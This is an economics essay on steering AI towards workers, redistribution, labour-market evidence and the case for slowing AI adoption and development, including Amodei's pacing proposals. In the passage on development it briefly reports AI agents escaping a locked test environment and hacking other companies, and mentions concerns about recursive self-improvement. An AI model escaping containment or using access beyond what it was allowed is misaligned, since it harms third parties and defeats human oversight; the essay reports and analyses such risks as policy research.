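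These results depend on what the government can observe and afford. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) assume it can set separate taxes for workers who build AI and workers whom AI replaces. It can then tax the higher wages of those who build AI to compensate those who are replaced, without slowing AI. Their result also requires that people work the same amount whatever the tax, whereas the 2020 study attributes much of the damage from labour taxes to people working less.

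### Buying automation and inventing it

The comparison between the worker and the software is about adoption, because the company chooses between options that already exist. A tax code can encourage companies to buy automation without changing what AI developers invent. Acemoglu and colleagues do not separate adoption from invention in their main model.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that technology companies decide which tools to develop and receive only part of the value those tools create. In this version, if past research has gone too far towards automation, the government should subsidise research into tools that create new tasks as well as equalise the taxes on labour and capital. This result is purely theoretical, and they leave estimating its size to future work. Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the study lacked direct evidence even on how taxes affect adoption,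 such as a comparison of countries or industries with different tax rates.

A payroll tax could influence invention by making labour more expensive, since automation patents appear to increase when wages rise. American payroll taxes alone probably have a weaker effect on AI, because developers sell to customers in many countries and the taxes affect only some of them. The 2025 research deduction affects developers more directly, but companies designing the Automator and the Assistant can claim it on the same terms. It rewards both for doing more research in the United States but gives neither a reason to change what it builds.

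## Does steering still help as AI does more of the work?

A tax code that favoured the AMT Assistant over the Automator would help aircraft technicians only as long as airlines had a use for their skills. If AI eventually does the whole job better and more cheaply, tools designed around technicians will not keep their pay up for long. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how far a society should steer technology in workers' favour and when it should rely on redistribution instead.

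### Why costly redistribution makes steering worthwhile

In the model, some people own machines, while others have only their labour, which comes in several types. Technology determines how much the economy produces and what each type of labour and each machine earns. An imaginary planner chooses the technology and gives a weight to each person's welfare. An extra pound usually counts for more when it goes to a poor person, because they gain more from it.

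If the planner could redistribute money at no cost, it would have no reason to steer technology. It would choose whichever technology produced the most and share the proceeds. But taxes discourage work and investment, and benefits cost money to administer, so the 2025 version of the paper adds a cost of redistribution that rises with the amount redistributed.

Suppose one technology produces £100, of which workers earn £40 and owners £60. Another produces £97, but workers earn £50 and owners £47. The government wants workers to have £50. If it can transfer money without loss, it should choose the first technology and move £10, which leaves owners with £50. If 30 per cent of the money is lost in the transfer, owners have to pay £14.29 for workers to receive £10, and keep £45.71. The second technology is then better for owners, who keep £47, and no worse for workers.

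More generally, suppose steering lowers total income by C and raises workers' income by G, and let k be the share of each pound that redistribution wastes. Steering is the cheaper way to help workers when

C < G × k ÷ (1 − k)

In the example, C is £3 and G is £10, so steering is better once redistribution wastes more than about 23 per cent. A country that can tax capital and pay benefits with little waste has less reason to steer. k is close to 1 for the call-centre worker in Manila, whom no American programme would pay.

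### What makes an innovation good for workers

Without any redistribution, the planner can judge an innovation by adding up its effects on everyone's earnings:

value of an innovation = sum over all people of (v × h × Δw)

Here h is the amount of labour a person sells, Δw is the change in pay for an hour of that labour, and v is the value of an extra pound to that person. The sum includes owners of machines in the same way, with machines in place of hours. An innovation therefore scores well if it raises demand for a kind of labour that poor people sell a lot of. The planner would subsidise such innovations and tax those with the opposite effect.

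The 2021 version extends the sum to an economy with many goods, where an innovation also helps people by making what they buy cheaper. The planner gives extra weight to price cuts on the goods that poorer people buy most. A technology that replaces some workers in food production could still do well by this test if it made food much cheaper.

Korinek and Stiglitz also separate an innovation's effect on total income from its effect on who receives it. If workers earn £60 and owners £40, and an innovation raises these to £62 and £48, total income grows by 10 per cent. Had everyone gained in proportion, workers would have £66 and owners £44. The innovation therefore combines a 10 per cent gain for everyone with a shift of £4 from workers to owners, which still leaves workers £2 better off than before.

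They find that when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, which they consider more plausible, a planner who wants higher wages should prefer innovations that make capital more productive. This runs against the intuition that governments should favour tools that make each worker more productive. For example, if machines need operators and the machines become twice as productive, operators become the bottleneck and can earn more. Doubling the operators' productivity instead would let a firm use fewer hours of their work for each machine.

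They also consider how many tasks to automate. In one example, machines and people divide the economy's tasks between them, and total output is highest when machines' share of the tasks equals their share of the available inputs. The table applies this to an economy with equal amounts of machinery and labour.

| Tasks automated | Total output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
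| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 98 | 58.8 | 39.2 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 64.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 66 | 16.5 |

In the example, reducing automation from 50 to 40 per cent of tasks lowers output by only 2 per cent and raises workers' income by almost 18 per cent. Reducing it from 30 to 20 per cent lowers output much more and barely raises workers' income. A little steering can therefore be worthwhile, but a lot of it can be wasteful even for a planner who cares mainly about workers. The example makes steering look better than it would be in practice because it holds the amount of machinery fixed. In reality, owners who earned so much less would invest less or move their money abroad.

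### Three stages in the decline of labour's value

Korinek and Stiglitz next consider what happens as labour gradually loses its economic value. As wages fall, the government has to transfer more money to workers, and each extra pound costs more to transfer. Steering becomes more valuable at first, because raising wages avoids some of that cost. But steering helps people through their wages, and a 10 per cent rise in a very small wage is worth very little. Once labour's value falls below a certain threshold, this limit outweighs the savings on transfers, and the benefits of steering decline.

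Some invented numbers illustrate the pattern. An economy always produces £100, and the government makes sure that workers end up with £50. Transferring £T to workers wastes £T²/100, so transferring £10 wastes £1 and transferring £40 wastes £16. Steering raises whatever workers earn by 10 per cent.

| Stage | Workers' pay | Transfer needed | Waste without steering | Waste with steering | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
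| Labour is still valuable | £40 | £10 | £1.00 | £0.36 | £0.64 |
| Labour is losing value | £25 | £25 | £6.25 | £5.06 | £1.19 |
| Labour is worth little | £5 | £45 | £20.25 | £19.80 | £0.45 |

If steering costs 50p in lost output, it is just worth doing in the first stage, clearly worth doing in the second and not worth doing in the third. With these numbers, it stops being worthwhile when workers' pay has fallen to about £24. By the third stage, people depend on redistribution for nine-tenths of their income, and the government does better to improve how it taxes and pays benefits than to keep using steering to raise wages.

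The real threshold depends on how quickly redistribution becomes more expensive and how much steering can change wages, and economists have no good estimate of either for AI. The threshold also depends on growth. If AI tripled the economy's output, a transfer of £45 would take a much smaller share of owners' income and would probably cost less to collect. The economy would then reach the threshold sooner, because redistribution would be a better alternative to steering.

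### When wages no longer support most people

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that past the threshold, steering should focus increasingly on human well-being and less on workers' productivity. Firms give too little weight to whether work is meaningful, sociable or satisfying, because markets don't price these things properly. Gans's meaning externality is a similar idea. A planner would give up some output for technology that improved people's lives in these respects, and would do so more readily as people became richer.

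The 2025 version extends this analysis to the case where labour earns nothing. If people find work a burden, they all eventually stop working, and the planner judges technology only by how much it improves life outside work. If people enjoy some work for its own sake, they keep doing some of it without pay, so technology that makes this work more enjoyable is still worth having, even though it doesn't affect anyone's income.

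People would still need money. In his INET article, Korinek suggests a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that rises automatically with non-labour income. A government could also own stakes in AI companies and distribute the returns. He sees steering as a way to gain time to build such institutions while most people can still live on their wages.

Redistribution on that scale would be expensive. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund a transfer to the public of 11 per cent of American GDP. If the government captured about 15 per cent of the income AI generates for its owners, AI would have to be roughly five to seven times as productive as existing automation at the tasks it takes over. If the government captured a third, AI would have to be only about 3.2 times as productive. Moving from a third to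 full nationalisation would lower the required productivity by less. With the government capturing about 15 per cent, a transfer of 5 per cent of GDP would require AI to be about 3.3 times as productive.

Nayebi's model assumes that AI creates no new tasks and that the range of tasks it can automate stays fixed, so it is a demanding test rather than a forecast. But it shows that a government can't count on having the money just because AI becomes powerful. The government would need to be able to tax AI profits or own part of the companies. Such policies may also be harder to pass once workers matter less to the economy, because threatening to strike would no longer gain them much. That is a reason to set up the policies before the threshold, while steering still works.

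### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on where the American economy stands comes from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's monthly records to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. By September 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment among experienced workers was stable.

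Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 revision uses records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 per cent. On the same measure, it was about 15 per cent in July 2025, according to 冷眸's Chinese commentary on the study, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026). If employment among less exposed young workers had grown from 100 to 110, a gap of 19 per cent would put employment among the more exposed at about 89, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Base pay has hardly changed, and the revision finds no widespread displacement across the economy.

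Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided occupations by how people use AI in them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks in their place. It was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them work. This is some of the best evidence that whether AI replaces or assists workers matters for jobs. It doesn't show that a different tool would have saved the lost jobs, because some work may be easier to hand over to AI however developers design it.

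It also does not show that AI caused the whole gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and an industry's sensitivity to interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the groups had begun to diverge before generative AI became widespread, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. 冷眸 adds that the results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the study allows for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive early indicators, not causal estimates.

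Data from a government survey of households are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. They found no jump, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

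The two studies can both be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment is lower in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. A household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect. The studies suggest that AI may have made it harder to enter some occupations but has not left large numbers of graduates without work.

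French data fit this reading. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. But fewer contracts have ended too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. AI could be having two opposite effects that offset each other, since it can make a firm more productive, so that it expands, while taking over some of its workers' tasks. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) sets out a model for separating the two effects, using data from 41 countries.

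### Pay and the labour share

The latest official US figures on jobs and pay are weak, but only some of that weakness points to AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less, on average, than a year earlier.

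The largest losses were in leisure and hospitality (31,000 jobs) and in transport and warehousing (13,000). Hotels and restaurants are not an obvious place to look for the effects of language models. Government employment also fell by 12,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hire less. One economist Rainey quotes thought the jobs report showed an economy at full employment, with few people left to hire.

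The American labour share has fallen further. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been falling for decades before generative AI existed. AI may also be lowering it without replacing anyone, because building data centres has brought enormous profits to the companies that sell chips.

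The current situation looks most like the first of the three stages, perhaps with signs of the second for young people in a few occupations. Most adults who want work still have it, and wages are still the main source of income for most households. If this is the first stage, the benefits of steering are still rising. That conclusion depends on how quickly AI's effects spread, and economists disagree about that.

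### Acemoglu's 5 per cent

Acemoglu expects AI to spread slowly. He estimated in 2024 that it would replace no more than 5 per cent of the work people do over the following ten years. His 2026 essay repeats this figure, but the repetition isn't new evidence for it. In the translation by 虎嗅网, he explains how he arrived at it. He expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, by the end of the 2020s. He then assumed that firms would actually automate about a quarter of this work within ten years, based on how slowly computers and electricity had spread.

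Acemoglu expects correspondingly small economic gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports his forecast of about 0.55 per cent more productivity over the decade and 1 to 1.5 per cent more GDP. The productivity gain is roughly the share of work that AI takes over multiplied by the saving on that work, so a 5 per cent share implies a saving of about 11 per cent. If AI instead took over 20 per cent of work and saved 30 per cent of its cost, productivity would rise by 6 per cent, about 11 times as much. The forecast therefore depends heavily on these assumptions, and Acemoglu told an interviewer in 2025 that his predictions were "just guesses", though he stood by their basis (Business Today, 2025).

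Acemoglu's forecast appears to have underestimated what AI can do, as he has partly conceded. He expected AI to take longer to become capable of complex cognitive work, which needs judgement and many kinds of reasoning. AI research is work of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

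His assumption about adoption has held up better. OpenAI's agents work for expert users at a company unusually keen to automate, yet they still failed at more than half of those tasks. Their success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, far more than most workers earn in a day, so a capable system may still be too expensive for ordinary jobs. Output per hour in the wider economy has not surged either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

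Electricity is Acemoglu's main precedent for slow adoption. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity. AI could spread faster, since software doesn't need new wiring in every building, but firms would still have to reorganise their work around it. Suppose AI becomes able to do half of all work by the early 2030s and Acemoglu is right that firms automate a quarter of what is possible. AI would then replace 12.5 per cent of work, which is two and a half times his forecast but still far less than half.

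AI's growing role in AI research is the best reason to doubt even this. If agents speed up the development of better agents, models may soon become cheap and reliable enough to remove some of the obstacles that now slow adoption. Since generators did not design better generators, electricity would then be a poor guide to what happens with AI.

### Which arguments need AGI to be distant

Some of the case for pro-worker AI depends on people continuing to do things that AI can't. Acemoglu believes collaboration will usually be more productive than automation, and has said that marketing AI agents as replacements for people is "a losing proposition" (quoted by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative). Collaboration has this advantage while agents make errors that a skilled person can catch. If an agent did the whole job reliably at a tenth of the cost, adding a person would make the work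 slower and more expensive.

The same difficulty applies to new tasks, which raise the demand for labour only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI. The machines that replaced weavers could not do the office jobs that appeared later. An AI system that could learn any cognitive task could do new work as soon as somebody thought of it. People might then keep only the tasks that customers want a human to do and, while robots remain clumsy, those that need a body.

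The wage-gap argument also weakens as AI becomes cheaper. If the machine that replaces a £100-a-day worker costs £10 instead of £90, the employer saves enough to compensate the worker several times over. Very capable AI would therefore reduce the problem of wasteful automation but worsen that of unequal ownership. Taxing labour more lightly than software would then do little for jobs, although governments would still need to replace the revenue they now collect from wages.

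Timing also affects how much a particular tool helps workers. Korinek and Stiglitz give satellite navigation as an example of technology that helps workers and the driverless car as an example of technology that harms them. Both affect people who drive for a living, and driverless cars may eventually eliminate the jobs that satellite navigation opened up. A subsidy for an assistive tool is still worthwhile if its benefits arrive within a few years. If a subsidy has to redirect research over several decades, as in some of the clean-energy models, its results may come too late to help.

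Other parts of the case for steering hold even if AGI is near. A search assistant that favours paying advertisers harms its users whether or not it could also do their jobs, and workplace surveillance remains unpleasant for anyone who still has a job. Research could still neglect prevention in favour of cures even if AI systems did all of it. Mazzucato's proposals for public ownership become more important if AGI is near, because income would increasingly go to whoever owned the machines. Steering towards well-being also becomes more important, as Korinek and Stiglitz's model predicts.

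Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he does not expect soon. People who do expect AGI soon can accept much of his theory and still recommend different policies. They might put less effort into designing tools for workers and more into deciding who will own the AI and share its profits.

Whether people choose the direction of technology may depend on how much of the research they still do. In slides from 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz described progress as "(for now, at least) driven by human decisions". Companies still decide what OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents work on, so taxes, public money and regulation can influence that research through the companies. If agents began to choose their own research problems, a policy that changed what their owners earned might not change what the agents invented.

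## When it pays to slow the adoption of AI

A government can also slow AI down, which would give taxes, public investment and new institutions more time to work. A delay may be worthwhile if people use it to find out whether a technology is harmful before they depend on it, although slowing AI does not in itself change its direction.

Economists have mostly studied the pace of adoption, meaning how quickly the economy takes up AI. But most proposals from AI companies and their employees in 2026 concern the pace of development, meaning how quickly AI's abilities improve.

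### Waiting to find out

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many industries, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one such as AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and the number of industries using it, and some industries can't switch back. One of their examples is secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

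Suppose AI would bring a country £10 billion of benefits in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case using it also does £40 billion of damage per period. By the end of the first period everyone will know whether it is harmful, but a country that has already adopted it cannot give it up.

If the country adopts AI immediately, it has an 80 per cent chance of gaining £20 billion and a 20 per cent chance of losing £60 billion, which is worth £4 billion on average. If it waits, it has an 80 per cent chance of gaining £10 billion in the second period and otherwise avoids AI altogether, which is worth £8 billion on average. Waiting gives up an average gain of £2 billion in the first period but avoids an average loss of £6 billion in the second.

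In the full model, time runs on indefinitely and each industry has its own best date to switch. An industry should adopt the new technology when

N − O > p × a × s × L

N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the gain from using the new one this year. On the right, p is the probability that the new technology is harmful, a is the yearly chance that the harm appears if it is harmful, and s is the chance that the industry is then stuck. L is the present value of what a stuck industry would lose, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

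As AI improves, N − O grows. Meanwhile p falls, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The least dangerous industries therefore adopt first, and the others follow.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, p starts at 20 per cent, a is 5 per cent, s is one half, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table applies the formula to these figures for two versions of AI, one improving faster than the other.

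| Year | Probability that AI is harmful | Industries using AI, if it improves 2.6% a year | Industries using AI, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up because halving the probability of harm roughly doubles the damage an industry can risk. Each halving therefore allows more industries to adopt AI than the previous one did, until all of them have.

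### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

By year 30, fewer industries should be using a faster-improving AI than a slower-improving one. The faster-improving AI is more productive, but because it is more capable, it also does more damage if it proves harmful. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that starts at £1 a year has a present value of about £71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and £500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Adopting a year earlier still gains only one year's extra output, so the possible loss grows much more than the gain.

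The result holds only when the damage is large. When the damage from harmful AI would be smaller than the value of what the AI produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

It also depends on the discount rate, which in their example is barely above the growth rate of the faster AI. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster AI and 31 years for the slower one. The argument for starting slowly still holds, but the paradox about growth doesn't, and the 60-year figure depends too heavily on such assumptions to serve as a recommendation. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and they set their starting probability by simply doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

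### Why firms adopt too soon

A firm that adopts AI gets the extra output but bears only part of any damage. Suppose, in the two-period example, the firms using AI would pay for £10 billion of the £40 billion of damage. Harmful AI would then cost them as much as it earned them. They would expect £16 billion from adopting immediately and £8 billion from waiting, so they would adopt immediately, although the country as a whole would be better off waiting.

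A tax could correct this. The firms ignore a 20 per cent chance of £30 billion of damage in each period, an expected loss of £12 billion over both periods. If the government charged them that much for adopting in the first period, they would expect to gain only £4 billion by adopting then and would wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single tax rate may not be enough, because firms can also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then adopt AI early. A uniform tax delays adoption in every industry but does not change which industries adopt it first. The government would need a separate rate for each industry, or would have to keep AI out of the most dangerous ones for a time. Either policy requires some knowledge of how much harm AI could do in different industries.

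### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about AI's dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only by using the technology. If learning happens only by doing, a country that delays adoption learns nothing about the harms while it waits.

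The next table uses the figures from the two-period example and varies how the country learns and whether it can give up AI. Amounts are average gains over both periods.

| How the country learns of harm | Can it give AI up? | Adopt immediately | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tests | No | £4bn | £8bn |
| From tests | Yes | £10bn | £8bn |
| Only from use | No | £4bn | £2bn |
| Only from use | Yes | £10bn | £2bn |

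Waiting is better only when tests can reveal the harm and the country can't withdraw AI later. But a country can also use AI in just part of its economy. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI. If harm can be discovered only through use and adoption is irreversible, the best choice with these figures is to use AI in two thirds of the economy in the first period, which is worth about £4.7 billion.

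As the possible damage grows, the decision to adopt AI comes to depend on whether it can be withdrawn. If harmful AI did £60 billion of damage per period, using AI in the first period would lose £2 billion on average. Where a country can discover the harm only by using AI, it should still adopt AI if it could later withdraw it, because what it learned would be worth £8 billion in the second period. A country that could not withdraw AI should not adopt it, because it would lose £4 billion on average over the two periods. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman therefore depends largely on whether people can contain and reverse harm once they have seen it.

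Whether slowing adoption is worthwhile depends on the harm. Some dangerous abilities show up in tests. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that discovers such an ability before releasing a model can delay the release while others repair their software.

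Tests are less informative about how people will change their behaviour. Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, uses education as an example. A short trial might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the personalised teaching that develops over several years. If schools also can't give AI up, they face the case in which partial adoption is best. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly argues for small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention trying AI in a few sectors first, but leave the analysis to future work.

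In a later working paper, Gans finds that holding companies liable after they cause harm often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability suits harm that a court can measure and a company can pay for, but it is much less suited to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or that no payment could undo.

### When the risk is extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models AI that raises economic growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. It assumes nobody learns about the risk over time, so the only question is how much of it to accept for the extra growth.

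Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. In the simplest version of the model, another year of AI is worth the risk until that multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. People's multiple rises as they get richer, because extra purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

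If extra consumption loses its value slowly (logarithmic utility), people should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4 per cent. People who agree about AI's dangers could therefore disagree about whether to keep using it.

### From adoption to development

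In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and it does damage only in the industries that adopt it. In practice, AI can do harm before a company sells it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Axios reported. Slower adoption by customers would not have prevented that.

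A week later, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow this research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said each company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory added that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

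Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation. AI companies would have to assess new frontier models for risks, submit them to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

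His most specific proposal on pace is to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before AI companies use a new model for AI research would slow development by delaying adoption in one industry, so Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning applies to it fairly well. AI research may be among the most dangerous places to use a new model, since a mistake could carry over into later models. Yet AI companies can use their own models there before anyone else has access, which is the wrong order of adoption. The waiting period would correct this only if tests during that time can reveal the problems that matter.

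### What six weeks can buy

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, its CEO, said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. It has paused some model launches, which slows adoption but lets development continue.

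The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Its estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
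| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. While a company waits, its researchers can use its previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". If the estimate is roughly right, his proposed waiting period would gain much less. But both estimates rely on one model of a process that nobody has observed.

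They also measure only how long dangerous capabilities would take to arrive. A delay is valuable for what people do with it, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if those capabilities arrived only three days later. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing its commercial cost to Anthropic, which can be large even when the public gains little time.

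Critics who expect safety research to take years think a slight slowdown is not enough. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports a long wait when the possible damage is large and irreversible, but it can't be used to determine how long, because that depends on how quickly researchers learn whether AI is safe.

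### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the companies' appeals for government help. In September he asked why they needed Washington's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

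Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down without permission. But the company bears all the losses from a delay, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. Companies acting alone will therefore tend to slow down too little, for the same reason that firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too soon.

The accusation of capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators cost money, and established companies can afford them more easily than new competitors. The waiting period would mainly restrict companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Amodei also opposes two things an industry seeking protection would probably want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would not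 let companies escape liability merely by complying with the new rules.

The power to block a model is harder to protect from capture. Lifland supports this power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements when using it, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. A fixed waiting period, like a uniform tax rate, leaves less room for lobbying, although someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough to need one.

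## Does competition between companies and countries leave a choice?

A government can make its own companies wait before using a new AI model, but not foreign ones. Technological determinists conclude that taxes, subsidies and waiting periods only change who develops the same technology first. Acemoglu and Johnson reject this in *Power and Progress*, in a passage that Gans quotes: "Technology does not have a preordained direction".

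### The case that AI's future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest recent case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that developers have no real choice between AI agents that do entire jobs and tools that help people do them, because competition will produce the agents whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley.

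Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed patent papers for nearly the same telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that it was the discoveries made only once that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

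Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Their remaining evidence concerns failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism from spreading. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within five years. Governments have held back nuclear power, but coal and gas can do the same job. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute. Barnett and colleagues accept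 that human cloning is a real exception so far. They say this is because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to bring its advantages quickly. They argue that AI will help workers while its abilities are limited and replace them once it no longer needs their help. A cleaner with a robotic arm can clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They also argue that any country that refuses AI will fall far behind. They welcome full automation, mainly for the medical cures and wealth they expect from it, but a person could agree that full automation is inevitable and still want to delay it.

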